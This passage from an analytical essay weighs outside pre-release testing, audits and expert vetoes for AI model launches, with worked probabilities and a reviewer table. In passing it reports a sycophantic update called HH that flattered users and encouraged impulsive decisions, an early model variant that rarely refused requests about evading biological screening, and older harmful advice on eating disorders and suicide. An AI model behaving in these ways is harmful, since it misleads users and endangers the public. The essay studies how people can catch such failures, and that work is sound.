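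The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own launch rules, including for small updates, if the standards cover them. That would help answer Georgetown Law's question about who authorised HH. But the reported commitments don't give auditors a veto over a release.

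Outside testers can influence a launch without a veto. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, tested with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, that rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated variant refused every request in that test. (With all the production safeguards on, the model had refused them throughout.)

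This worked well because SecureBio could test a specific failure that OpenAI also wanted to fix, and had time to retest the model. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the launch. A similar arrangement seems feasible for sycophancy, since an outside group could run paired conflicts or live chats in a few days.

Outside testing would be harder to do for every ordinary update. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year, and HH was meant to be a subtle one. Testing each for three weeks would have been possible, taking 15 weeks of that year. But Cursor can ship a new version of its coding agent every five hours, so no outsider could review each version before release. For products like that, an outside check has to cover the release rules and a sample of the decisions.

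### Should experts have a veto?

The best argument for letting experts veto a launch is that they noticed something wrong with HH that the evaluations and the A/B test didn't detect. People can notice a problem that nobody has thought to measure. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, asked the company's technology about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI published its estimates of how many users show signs of distress five years later. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

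But experts also raise false alarms. Imagine that one update in ten is harmful, and that the experts object to 60% of harmful updates and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 100 updates, they object to six harmful ones and nine harmless ones, so only 40% of their objections are correct. Blocking is still worthwhile if

$$0.4 \times \text{harm avoided} > 0.6 \times \text{cost of delay}$$

which means that the harm has to be more than one and a half times as bad as the delay. For a chatbot with 500 million weekly users, releasing a model that fuels anger and encourages impulsive decisions is plausibly far worse than releasing a good update a few weeks late.

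OpenAI launched HH because it treated the good A/B result as a reason to discount the experts. For sycophancy, a good result can instead be a reason to trust their objection more. Suppose 40% of expert objections are correct, and 80% of harmful updates do well in the A/B test because they flatter people, compared with half of harmless ones. When an update that experts object to does well in the test, the chance that the objection is correct rises from 40% to about 52%. If users were instead more likely to reject harmful updates, as they would with a model that crashes, a good A/B result would be a sound reason to discount the objection. The weight an A/B test deserves against expert judgement therefore depends on whether users can recognise the harm.

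Experts may also disagree. A company can reduce the effect of individual quirks by asking several people to review the model separately. The table assumes five independent reviewers, each with the error rates above.

| Objections needed to block | Harmful updates blocked | Harmless updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 91% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 1% |

Requiring two objections to block a release is much better than relying on a single reviewer. But the benefit is smaller if the reviewers discuss the model before giving their verdicts or all have the same taste in prose, because their opinions then aren't independent.

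Adding reviewers won't settle a disagreement about values. When OpenAI's staff debated whether to let the companion app Replika use its technology, Krueger and others thought it was risky, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content in 2021, but in late 2025 it was preparing to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Reasonable people could support either policy, so a team with a veto may impose its own view of what users should want.

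It's also hard to tell whether the experts are any good. Even if they were right about all five major GPT-4o updates, their accuracy could still be only 55%, since someone that accurate would get all five right about one time in twenty. If experts approve a harmful model, the company may eventually find out from users, but if they block a harmless one, nobody outside the company uses it and the mistake may never be discovered. The public can't know, for example, whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have been less dangerous in practice than its test results suggested.

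A company can partly get around this by giving reviewers unlabelled old models. If they can't distinguish HH from the updates that caused no trouble, their veto isn't worth much. But reviewers who remember HH's style would have an unfair advantage, and a model that resembles HH may be easier to catch than a new kind of failure.

Formal metrics are easier to audit, but they also depend on judgement, because someone chose the prompts, wrote the judge's instructions and set the margin. If experts can object only after someone has built a metric for their concern, they can't block the first model that fails in a new way, as HH did.
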